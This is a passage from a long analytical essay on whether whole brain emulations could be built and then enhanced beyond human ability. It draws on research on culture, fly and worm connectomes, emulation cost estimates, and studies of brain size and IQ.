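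In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet makes a more careful claim. He accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that self-improving systems are real. He denies only that these systems improve explosively, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. By this argument, machines could still rise far above human level, but only gradually.

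He does not appear to have withdrawn the essay. His website still listed it in August 2026, with a summary that attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence. "Future of AI", a chapter in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, makes a different criticism, that language models are so sensitive to small details that changing a person's name in a question can make their answers worse. This criticism does not apply to a copied brain, which would be no more easily confused than the original.

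Heylighen's objection to Chalmers resembles Chollet's but is more basic. He argues that a mind needs a body and surroundings, so a bare brain in a computer would not think properly. Chalmers replies that the surroundings could be simulated, or the AI could be put into a robot body among other intelligent systems. Heylighen also suggests that machines might lack values, which would slow any intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers says Heylighen's only reason for this is that values need a rich environment, so the worry disappears once the machine has one.

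A robot body would fully answer Heylighen's objection but only partly answer Chollet's. It would give a copy the same environment that people have, and Chollet thinks that environment holds people back.

### What a human brain gets from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the most detailed case that human ability depends on culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), he argues that our species succeeded mainly because people learn from one another, so skills too complicated for anyone to invent alone can build up over generations.

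He discusses an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

| | Physical tests, correct answers | Social tests, correct answers |
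|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | About 36% |
| Orangutans | About 59% | About 33% |

The children had much larger brains than the chimpanzees but were no better at solving physical problems. They were better at dealing with other people, and especially at learning from them, though the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests. The result suggests that much of a human adult's advantage over chimpanzees comes from what she learns after the age of two. It does not show that an adult without any culture would reason like a chimpanzee, because a toddler's brain is still growing and many of the apes were older.

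Deutsch has a very different theory of the mind but also gives culture a central place. In Sana's podcast, he suggests that human creativity first evolved to help people acquire culture from each other. An ape can copy a simple movement but not a complex action whose purpose it doesn't understand, whereas early humans could guess the purpose. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years they used this ability almost entirely to work out what other people were doing and wanted, and very rarely to wonder whether there was a better way to make a campfire. He admits that the theory is unorthodox. If it is even roughly true, brains with full human creativity existed for a very long time and produced almost no progress.

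For an emulated engineer, this matters less than it might seem, because the scan of her brain would capture her education. She would still need books, instruments and colleagues, as the original did.

A machine that reproduced only the brain's learning method would need something to learn from, as Byrnes accepts, and a desire to learn from it. Deutsch rejects what the philosopher Karl Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, the idea that a teacher pours knowledge into a pupil. In his view, the pupil has to guess what the teacher means, using the teacher's words and behaviour as clues. Giving the machine the whole internet would therefore help only if it was good at guessing what people meant.

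This makes Byrnes's suggestion of giving the machine less interest in status and gossip look riskier. An interest in what others are doing and whom they admire may be part of why children learn so well. A builder who removed it could end up with a machine that was excellent at tasks like stacking blocks but slow to learn from others. Builders could test this, and they could also wait until the machine had matured before reducing its social interest.

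### Giving a copy a culture

A copy with a real or simulated body, tools and access to the written record would have most of what Chollet says a brain depends on. It would lack a better civilisation than ours, but brains made civilisation. Every tool, theory and law that now helps people think began as somebody's idea, and better or faster minds would add new ones more quickly.

Human culture can raise ability without any change to the brain. In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and that cultural development adds further gains. He argued that these trends, left alone, would eventually produce extremely high intelligence. Chalmers replied that at this rate people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of AI++. He also doubted that economic and cultural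 growth would close the gap within centuries. Hanson's point counts against a fixed ceiling at human level, though Chalmers's reply suggests that culture is a slow way to rise above that level, at least when the learners are human.

Joel Hellermark, one of the hosts of Sana's podcast, suggested to Deutsch that knowledge spreads slowly among people because each person has to take in an explanation before building on it. Millions of instances of an artificial mind, he said, could build on each other's ideas at once. Deutsch answered that the world already has billions of people and wastes most of their creativity, so he saw no reason why artificial minds would be any better to have around than humans.

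If receiving knowledge is the difficult part, as his own theory holds, then copying a mind after it has learned something skips that part. Once the copies' experiences diverged, they would still have to learn from each other in the usual way.

Deutsch also objected that copies would be too alike. When Hellermark asked about a billion minds at Deutsch's level, Deutsch said that having two might be an advantage. He argued that people are valuable because they differ, and that a billion clones would all want the same job. He cited the law of comparative advantage, which says that people gain from trade by specialising in what they do relatively best. But identical workers can specialise too. A thousand copies of a gifted student could each study a different subject, and after twenty years they would know very different things, even if they still had the same blind spots.

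## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Before a thousand copies of a gifted student could study a thousand subjects, engineers would have to copy one student. What they learned in doing so would affect what they could do next. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes two programs they might produce.

One kind of brain copy is a gigantic list of measurements. It records that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse, and so on for the whole brain. The program thinks as the person did, but nobody can read it, and random changes will usually break it. The other kind looks more like ordinary machine-learning code. Its programmers have worked out what the brain's parts are for, so the learning algorithms have sensible names, and only the person's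 memories, beliefs and desires remain as unreadable tables of numbers.

The owners of the unreadable program could speed it up and duplicate it, but they wouldn't know how to improve it beyond human level. With the readable program, they could try training a new mind whose cortex had ten times as many neurons. Byrnes would prefer the unreadable one, since a copy of a kind and clever person that nobody can tamper with seems fairly safe, but he doesn't think anyone can make it.

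### Copying part by part

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders could copy a brain with little understanding of how it works as a whole. The builders would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses and estimate how it behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model, using rules for how each part changes over time. If rhythmic firing across the brain helps people combine ideas, for example, an accurate simulation of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders don't know about it. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) still describes the aim as copying intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

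The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which someone could try this. A model made of whole brain regions would need little computing power, but its builders would need a theory of what each region computes, which nobody has. A model made of single molecules would need hardly any theory beyond physics, but no computer could run it. The useful levels lie in between. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most experts chose levels 4 to 6:

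- Level 4 tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes.
- Level 5 adds the ion channels in the cell's membrane, along with the voltages and currents they produce.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each part of the cell.

Two participants thought builders might at first have to model the brain at level 8 or 9, which covers the states of proteins and their locations in the cell.

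The plan assumes that the brain has some level at which builders can copy it while ignoring everything below. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, because the atoms affect the light only in bulk. They can't do this with a turbulent fluid, where tiny eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid at every level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible.

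Hanson argues that because the brain evolved to process signals reliably, the parts of a cell that carry signals should be well insulated from the rest of its chemistry. He points out that artificial ears and eyes already work on this principle. The argument is good for fast electrical signals but weaker for slow chemical changes that adjust how a neuron responds, because those changes are part of the processing. Also, an artificial ear only has to deliver a signal to a living brain, which can learn to make sense of it.

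Sandberg and Bostrom also say that nobody will emulate a brain without some understanding of its function. Builders need theories to work out which data matter, and they need to know something about high-level behaviour to test the result.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Some enthusiasts hope for a shortcut, in which the builders need only a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum examines this hope in *Everything and More* (2022). Like Chalmers, he thinks a simulated body would answer the objection that minds need bodies. He is much more worried about what the map omits. A typical connectome leaves out:

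- how strong each synapse is and how long a signal takes to cross it;
- the ion channels that make one neuron respond differently from another;
- direct electrical connections between neurons;
- neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can switch a whole circuit on or off;
- hormones from the adrenal and sex glands;
- glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell;
- changes inside a cell, such as which genes are active, that can last for hours or longer;
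- the rules by which experience strengthens and weakens connections.

Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and Mandelbaum thinks it is reasonable to expect them to matter at least as much in people. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

He concludes that anyone who believes a mind can be copied must accept one of two views. The first is that the mind depends on processes below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Copying is then still possible in principle, but builders will have to know much more than they hoped, and emulation loses its main attraction. The second is that some of the mind depends on the brain's actual biology, in which case no program will have that part.

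He takes the biological view of consciousness seriously, though he doesn't claim it is true. One argument for it comes from Ned Block, who cites an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters. They seem to experience all twelve but can name only three or four. Block infers that people experience more than they can report, which is a problem for theories that define consciousness as information available to the rest of the mind.

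Mandelbaum then argues that a copy without consciousness might not be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might want nothing. A billion copies that wanted nothing would sit idle, and their owners would not know how to motivate them.

His list of omissions is a strong objection to relying on a connectome alone, but a much weaker one to the roadmap, which already includes ion channels and chemical concentrations. He also assumes too quickly that a copy needing more detail would need more understanding. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, a finer-grained copy needs more data and computing but less theory. If molecules turned out to matter, the project might well become hopeless because of the amount of measurement required, but it still wouldn't require a deeper understanding of how thinking works.

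The argument about motivation conflates accurate copies of a brain with inaccurate ones. If an emulation reproduces every signal in a physicist's brain, including the ones that make her sit down and work, its simulated motor neurons will fire as hers did, and it will do physics whether or not it feels anything. A copy that left out dopamine might be apathetic, but that would be because it failed to copy her brain accurately.

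### What the fly simulations achieved

Fruit flies are the best test so far of how much a brain's wiring can do by itself. To make FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fly's brain, people spent 33 person-years correcting the neuron tracings that software had made from microscope images. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation, which they published in *Nature* in 2024.

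Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the researchers added little to the map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron had the same threshold, baseline voltage, time constant and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* was *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, counted as negative when *j* inhibits its targets. The researchers used one value of *c* for the whole brain and found it by trial and error.

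They then activated the sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 brain emulation report, describes the result in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, 2026). The firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, which the researchers checked against real flies.

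That is impressive for a model in which about 140,000 neurons differ only in their connections. It shows that builders can get some behaviour right without knowing why the circuit is shaped as it is. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains are much alike from one fly to the next and that inborn wiring determines much of their behaviour, whereas learning matters more in a mammal's cortex. An emulated physicist would be useful because of what the original had learned, and much of that presumably lies in the exact strengths of her synapses, which no single constant could recover.

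In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems claimed to have gone further by connecting an emulation of a fly's whole brain to a simulated body that showed several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the body ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Eon had released the code for its brain model, which built on the one Shiu's team had already published, but it had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain.

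FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the muscles. Anyone who used that map to move a body had to supply the link between brain and muscles some other way, and a cleverly designed link could produce most of the behavior.

A newer map removes this obstacle. The Janelia research campus, with help from Google, has released a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system that includes the nerve cord and has about 166,000 neurons. By September 2026, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games, steering robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations, and most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop, in which the simulated senses drive the connectome and the connectome drives the movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm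 game Beat Saber said that it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task with almost any network underneath.

Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem, and he says nobody has uploaded a fly.

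### Checking a copy that nobody understands

When a simulation goes wrong, its builders have to find what they left out. Shiu's team knew how a fly reacts to sugar, so they could tell whether their model was behaving correctly. Byrnes thinks builders who don't know what a circuit is for will usually be unable to find what is missing.

One of his examples is milk release. While young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. Somebody who knew this could program the pattern in a few lines of code. But researchers took decades to build a model of the individual neurons that produce the pulses, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. The neurons turned out to coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs.

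In another example, an animal that becomes nauseous a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food later. The mechanism appears to rely on two chemical changes in neurons of the cortex. Both begin within half an hour of the taste, and one fades after about three hours, the other after about eight. An experimenter who recorded those neurons for a few seconds at a time would find that they responded inconsistently, and wouldn't know why. An upload wouldn't need food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes make it easier to return to an idea from three hours earlier, which a scientist needs to be able to do.

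He also cites a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls movements of a lobster's stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. This example is less convincing, because someone can copy a system without being able to explain it, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention the same circuit as one of the few whose models come close to the real thing's complexity. But copying the nervous systems of small animals has also been slow. Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models that combine the worm's wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, but still fall well short of everything the worm does.

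A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed avoiding the neuroscience altogether. Researchers would fill a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial network to control a digital mouse until it behaved just like the real one. The 2025 report illustrates the problem with copying anyone this way, using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent one, because the diary doesn't contain enough information to determine the brain that produced it. Recording more of her behaviour would supply some of the missing information, but the network might still learn to imitate her by a different method from the one her brain uses, and might then act quite differently from her in a new situation.

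### The outlook for mice and humans

Most published cost estimates concern the wiring map alone:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Connectome of a mouse, 70 million neurons | $7.2–21.3 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Schons, 2026 | The same | About $100 million | About 5 years |
| 2025 report | Capturing all aspects of a brain with under a million neurons | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Potentially within the decade |

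In the Wellcome estimate, nearly all the money goes to people who check the software's tracing. Schons's essay attributes the drop in price to three developments. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can image it. Protein labels can give neurons distinct colours, which makes them easier to follow. And Google's PATHFINDER program does much of the checking.

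His figure is about $1.40 per neuron. Recent projects on young zebrafish paid roughly $100 per neuron, so he is counting on the cost falling about seventyfold. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report's data, shows the price falling towards about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion, which a rich country could afford if it made the project a high priority.

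Schons expects the first emulations of flies or young fish within years. He thinks his readers could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades. Mandelbaum reports that in 2014 Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of this happening by 2064. Eon is much more ambitious and plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly emulation.

Even with a map of a human brain, the builders would still have to work out how each neuron behaves, and more money might not solve that problem. The obvious method is to record the living brain and adjust the model until its activity matches. According to the 2025 report, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while picking out every spike. Even a complete recording might not determine the model's parameters, since different settings can produce the same activity, so researchers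 also have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. Nobody is going to do that throughout a person's brain, although it can be done throughout a worm's nervous system.

The report therefore recommends collecting every kind of data from small animals and using it to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Builders could then apply the method to a dead human brain. Computing power is a smaller problem. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a simplified simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, although they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan.

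If this plan works, the builders of the first human emulation will know a great deal about what neurons do, but they might still have no idea what makes one arrangement of neurons more intelligent than another. An emulation may therefore fall somewhere between Byrnes's two programs, with readable rules for each type of cell but no readable account of how a hundred billion cells together produce a person who can do physics.

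### Whether brain-inspired AI would arrive first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that people working towards brain emulation would understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build a brain-like AI before an emulation was ready, and that somebody would presumably do so.

A useful emulation has to be able to learn, so its builders need the brain's learning rules. Once they have those rules, they can teach an untrained machine instead and skip most of what makes emulation hard, including scanning a particular person's brain and accurately modeling that person's hormones. The tools for emulation would also be useful before a whole brain is copied, because a laboratory that can copy one could have copied a small patch of cortex years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom include such partial emulations among their milestones, and list AI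 as one of the fields that could use the results.

Builders would also be tempted to replace the parts they couldn't work out. If they couldn't discover how some type of neuron changes over a day, for example, they could train an artificial substitute until the whole system performed well. A part that works is easier to find than one that matches the original person's, so each substitute might make the machine more capable but less like that person. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Far more people work on AI, and they would have good reason to use anything helpful that the emulation researchers published.

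So far, though, wiring maps have not given AI developers a new general learning method. A map shows the connections an animal ended up with but reveals little about the process that produced them. A project that only made maps could bring emulation closer without revealing the learning rules, and Byrnes himself favours mapping a human brain. But somebody would have to find those rules before the maps could be used to build a working emulation of a person. Worms and flies also have no cortex, so their maps are a poor guide to what a map of a human brain would reveal.

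A partial emulation might also be of little use. If builders captured the fast electrical signals but none of the slower changes, their copy might behave like the original for half a minute and then fail to remember anything it had heard. Developers with access to language models would have no use for it. Useful results would then come late, once the copy could learn, and by that point little work might remain to complete the emulation.

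How short it would be depends on the earlier dispute about whether intelligence has a simple core. If the cortex runs one learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes, an engineer could extract that algorithm and discard nearly everything else, and brain-like AI should come first by a wide margin. If human intelligence is more like Block's bag of tricks, an engineer who understood half the tricks might have nothing worth selling, while an emulation would include them all, so emulation could come first. Byrnes expects uploads to lead by at most a couple of years if their builders have reverse-engineered the brain, because such discoveries are hard to keep secret. That reason would not apply to an emulation that nobody understood.

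## Whether a copied brain could be made more able than its original

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that somebody might enhance an upload into strong superintelligence, but he did not say what the enhancement would be. Chalmers also allows for modified emulations and gives no details either. Builders who understood single neurons well but the whole brain poorly would need changes that could work without a full theory of thinking.

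### What engineers could change

The most obvious change is to add neurons. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, opens with an argument by someone who had grown nerve cells from stem cells. He explains that surgeons can't add brain tissue to a patient because they would have to supply it with blood, get the balance of supporting cells right, and weave long nerve fibres through a tangle of existing ones. A program has no blood vessels, and its fibres take up no room, so engineers could add a simulated neuron by adding entries to a table.

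Engineers who added neurons to a copied brain would still have to decide what to connect them to. They could start cautiously by duplicating existing neurons. Each duplicate would receive the same inputs as its original, and the engineers would halve the strength of both neurons' outgoing connections so that the rest of the brain received the same signals as before. The enlarged brain would at first be no more able than the original. It would improve only if learning led the neurons in each pair to respond to different things, and nobody knows how well an adult's brain would use the extra neurons. Engineers could start from a younger person's brain, or they could make the synapses change faster, though this would risk overwriting what the person already knew.

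A related change would enlarge working memory, which holds what a person can keep in mind at once. Someone who can hold four ideas can compare six pairs of them without looking anything up, and holding eight would raise that to 28 pairs. This might help a great deal with long proofs or large programs, but engineers would first have to find out what sets the limit. Adding neurons might raise the limit if it depends on how many neurons take part, but might make no difference if the limit exists because too many active ideas interfere with each other.

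Other changes would alter settings that affect the whole brain, such as how easily neurons fire or how many receptors they have for a given neurotransmitter. Drugs already do this crudely. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a chapter on enhancing living people, notes that methylphenidate and amphetamine help people concentrate for longer but make thought less relaxed and wide-ranging. An earlier version of the chapter, *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), cites studies in which hard mental effort lowered blood glucose by about 5% and extra glucose improved performance on demanding tasks. An emulated brain could have an ideal supply of simulated glucose all the time. Engineers could also adjust one type of receptor in one region, which no pill can do.

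The writer in the online discussion adds that receptor settings influence what a person finds pleasant. An employer could adjust them to make an emulated engineer enjoy debugging, which would raise her output without making her better at reasoning. Byrnes wants a similar improvement in motivation for his learning machine.

Engineers could also connect the copied brain directly to other software. People now send information to computers by typing, speaking and drawing, which are slow and somewhat inaccurate. A fast link to a calculator, a database or a proof checker would remove that delay. The discussion suggests assessing the brain and its tools as a single system if the link is good enough. That system could be far more able than a person at a desk, even though the brain itself might be unchanged. But the link would be useful only if the brain learned to interpret what came through it,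 because a brain has no inborn way to read a database.

Bostrom's 1998 paper also suggests copying a skill from one machine to another. If one artificial mind became excellent at chemistry, others could load its program or its table of connection strengths and skip the training. He says combining the best parts of several minds would depend on whether they had standard modules. Two people's brains do not have matching neurons, so a chemist's connections would be meaningless in a lawyer's brain. Skills might transfer more easily between two recent copies of the same person, whose neurons still correspond one to one.

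### Trying many edits and keeping the best

Engineers who did not know which changes would help could try many small ones. They could save the emulation before each change, restore it if the change did harm, and know exactly how the altered version differed from the original. A doctor who tests a drug on two groups of patients can't do any of this, because her patients differ in many ways besides the drug and she can't return them to their condition before they took it.

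Restoring a saved state also makes testing fairer, because the copy won't remember the questions as a person retaking a test might. Engineers could give one copy the same test thousands of times. They would need to, because brains are so noisy and chaotic that engineers could learn little from a single comparison about whether an edit had helped.

Suppose one test session measures a copy's ability with a typical error of five IQ points, while a typical edit changes her true ability by only half a point. Averaging 2,500 sessions would reduce the error to a tenth of a point, so testing 1,000 edits that thoroughly would take 2.5 million sessions. If each took an hour, a company that could run 200,000 copies at human speed would finish in about 13 hours, but one that could run only ten would need 28 years. Either is possible, given the uncertainty about how much computing power an emulation needs.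 The online discussion assumes that such experiments would be "very inexpensive" and describes running billions of them, but that assumption holds only if an emulation takes little computing power to run.

The gain from each round would depend on how often edits help. If their effects followed a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 1,000 edits would add about 1.6 points. If the average edit lowered ability by a point, with the same spread, the best would add only about 0.6. Engineers could then start again from the improved copy. Twenty rounds at the higher figure would add 32 points if the gains added up and good edits did not become harder to find, but nobody has data on either assumption.

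Choosing copies by test score also risks improving only their performance on the test. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a short test can predict a lot about a person. Chalmers points out that correlations like this need not hold in artificial systems. After many rounds of selection, an altered brain might score much higher on the test without being any better at physics. Engineers could use a wider range of tasks, but the most informative ones, such as a year of original research, are also the slowest. A one-hour test would also miss any harm that took months to appear.

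### How much small differences matter

The first reason to expect some edits to help is that people differ so much in ability. Human brains all share nearly the same plan and use about the same amount of energy, yet some people prove theorems that most others can't understand. Training explains some of this difference but probably not all of it, so small differences between brains seem able to cause large differences in ability.

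This evidence covers only the range of ability found in existing people. Making an average person's copy as able as a great mathematician would be remarkable, but Chalmers would still not call it AI+. To get further, engineers would have to combine advantages that no single person has all of. Suppose that 100 independent features of the brain each come in a better and a worse form, equally common and equally important. People would have 50 of the better forms on average, with a standard deviation of five. Among eight billion people, the luckiest would have about 81, which would leave 19 for engineers to improve. Real features are unlikely to be so independent. Some of the better forms might conflict with each other, and engineers would have to know what they were to give a copy all of them.

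The difference between people and other apes supports the same conclusion. As Byrnes noted, little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so whatever gives people their advantage is probably fairly simple. Bostrom and colleagues added in 2021 that brains grew quickly in the human lineage, which suggests that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control brain size.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in human and other primate brains by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. She found that the number of neurons in primates rises roughly in proportion to brain mass and that humans fit this pattern, which suggests that the human brain is in many respects a large but otherwise typical primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cortex, roughly two to three times her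 estimates for the cortices of other great apes.

If multiplying a primate's cortical neurons by two or three helped to produce language and science, doubling them again might also do something impressive. But language and science also depend on culture, so although the extra neurons were plausibly part of the cause, we can't tell from this comparison how much a further increase would achieve alone.

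### Brain size and test scores

Researchers have measured the effect of brain size within humans much more often. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of brain volume and intelligence, covering 194 separate samples and 26,764 people. They found a correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. An early brain-scan study had reported 0.51, but later and larger studies mostly found lower correlations.

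The result also depends on which studies researchers include and how they combine them. Pietschnig and colleagues tried many reasonable choices and got correlations between 0.10 and 0.37. The correlations were higher for tests that measure general ability well. Researchers also appear to have been more likely to publish strong results, and two of the methods for correcting this lowered the estimate to about 0.20.

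A single large study avoids combining results from different scanners and tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and at least one mental test. The correlation between brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276. A model with several measures of the whole brain, including the condition of its white matter, explained 13.6% of the differences in intelligence among the older participants and 5.4% among the middle-aged. Some of the link in older people may therefore reflect how well their brains have aged.

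A correlation does not prove that bigger brains make people more intelligent. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, might increase both brain size and test scores. Researchers can rule out some such explanations by comparing siblings, who grow up in the same household. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, by Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, reports one such comparison. But according to Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, earlier sibling studies had fewer than 100 participants. With 1,022 participants, they found a highly significant correlation within families. A small sample can easily miss an effect this modest, so the larger study deserves more weight.

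Genetic studies also support a causal link between brain size and intelligence. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* compared genetic data on brain volume from 47,316 people with data on intelligence from 269,867, and found a genetic correlation of 0.24. This means that gene variants associated with a larger brain also tend to be associated with higher intelligence scores. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length, associates with intelligence* treats the genes a child happens to inherit as a natural experiment. Its results suggest that genes for a larger head in infancy raise later test scores, but the same genes might affect intelligence in some other way and increase head size only as a side effect.

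### A brain ten standard deviations larger

These figures allow a rough prediction of an enlarged copy's IQ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so with a correlation *r*, a brain *k* standard deviations larger than average has a predicted score 15*rk* points above average. Brains in the UK Biobank study had an average volume of about 1.17 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.11 litres. The table uses the main estimate from Pietschnig and colleagues and the two extremes of their range.

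| Size above average | Brain volume | IQ gain if *r* = 0.10 | If *r* = 0.24 | If *r* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.28 litres | 1.5 points | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.50 litres | 4.5 points | 10.8 points | 16.7 points |
| 10 standard deviations | 2.28 litres | 15 points | 36 points | 56 points |

On the main estimate, nearly doubling the size of an average person's brain would raise her IQ from 100 to 136, a score that about one person in 120 already reaches. If the engineers instead started with someone with an IQ of 170, the formula would give 206, which fewer than one person in a trillion should reach. IQ measures people by their rank among other people, so a score of 206 has no clear meaning, and the engineers would have to find out what the enlarged copy could do.

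The prediction assumes that the whole correlation is causal and that the relation stays linear far beyond any brain yet measured. The UK Biobank researchers excluded everyone more than four standard deviations from the average before they began. Outside that range the relation could level off or reverse, just as extra height would stop helping a basketball player who grew too tall to run.

The comparison between men and women suggests that the formula can fail even for brains of ordinary size. Men's brains are on average about 1.41 standard deviations larger than women's, as Cox and colleagues note, but men and women differ little or not at all in average intelligence. At 3.6 points per standard deviation, the formula would predict a gap of about five points. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections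 probably make up for the difference in size. Engineers who changed only the size might therefore gain less than the table predicts.

They might also gain more. Total volume includes supporting cells and wiring as well as neurons, so it is an imprecise measure of whatever matters. If the true cause were, say, the number of neurons in a few regions, enlarging those regions would do more than enlarging everything. Volume does not account for 94% of the variation, so other changes could be much more effective than adding size.

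All these studies have another weakness as evidence about enlarging an adult's emulation. In people with large brains, the extra neurons took part in learning to see, speak and reason from the beginning, whereas engineers would be adding neurons to a mind that had already learned to do these things without them. The studies are more relevant to a machine that copies the brain's learning method, because its builders could enlarge it before it learned anything.

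### Larger cortices without human language

Whales and dolphins are a problem for Byrnes's view of the cortex, and they are also the standard counterexample to the idea that more cortex means more intelligence. Bostrom describes an experiment to show that dolphins lack language. Researchers divided a pool with a net and put a dolphin in one half, where it learned to work a device that released fish into both halves. They then moved it to the other half and put a second dolphin in with the device. If the first dolphin could have explained the device, the second should have learned to use it faster, but on average it took just as long.

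Bostrom goes too far in saying this established his point, since an animal might have some language but no words for levers, or no habit of giving instructions. But the first dolphin had a good reason to explain, because it would have got fish too, and the result is what one would expect if it couldn't explain.

The comparison refutes the claim that a large cortex is enough for human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that enlarging a human brain would not help. If the difference between people and whales is as simple as Bostrom suggested, an emulation of a person would already have whatever whales lack, and the question would be whether more cortex helps a human brain. Brain size may also be misleading when comparing species. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but its cortex has fewer than six billion neurons by Herculano-Houzel's count. A low neuron count may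 not explain the difference for whales, since published estimates of their cortical neurons disagree widely and some are higher than the human figure.

The example of whales is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a brain without understanding it. If a few basic parameters account for the difference between whale and human intelligence, then changing them can have enormous effects, for better or worse.

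### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg raise a general objection to enhancing people, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a proposed change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? Evolution has produced brains far more capable than anything engineers had designed when the paper was written, and doctors often do harm even when they only try to repair what is broken. One should therefore be suspicious of any simple change that seems to make people cleverer without any drawback.

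Bostrom and Sandberg use the challenge to sort promising changes from unpromising ones, and they do not think it rules out enhancement. For each change, they ask whether there is a good explanation for why evolution has not made it. They discuss living people, but the same question applies to changes in an emulation, where their three kinds of answer often apply even better.

The first is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For ancestors who were often short of food, the energy needs of a larger brain were a serious disadvantage. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, and growing more of the brain after birth would have prolonged a dangerous childhood. Many people now have plenty of food and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, so Bostrom and Sandberg think a moderate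 increase in brain growth passes the test.

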